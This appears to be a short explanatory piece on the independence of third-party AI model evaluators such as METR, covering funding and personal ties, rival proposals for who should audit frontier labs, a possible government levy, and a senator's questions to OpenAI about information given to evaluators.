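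METR says it takes no funding from frontier labs, which removes a paid auditor's usual reason to be lenient. But other kinds of dependence remain, such as free access to models, friendships and the hope of a job. None of these shows that METR softened a finding, and its November report on Anthropic was unflattering. Still, readers shouldn't have to judge an evaluator's independence by whether its latest report was harsh. The disclosure rules and waiting periods that Brundage and colleagues propose would help, and evaluators could also keep staff off cases that involve a spouse.

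Some of the objections came from people with their own interests. Competitors did not want an evaluator close to Anthropic, and White House officials had often dismissed calls for oversight as attempts by leading labs to capture their regulators. The suggested replacements were not obviously more independent. Elon Musk proposed that American and Chinese labs review each other's models, although rivals would have an incentive to find fault. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, already evaluates AI systems, but for paying clients. A White House official said the leading companies should agree on what they wanted, which would let them choose their own inspectors.

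A government could pay evaluators from a levy on all the labs, so that no single company controlled their income, but the levy would not give them access to the labs' information. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI in September whether it had refused METR and Redwood any information about the Hugging Face incident, and why it had given them data for only a limited period.
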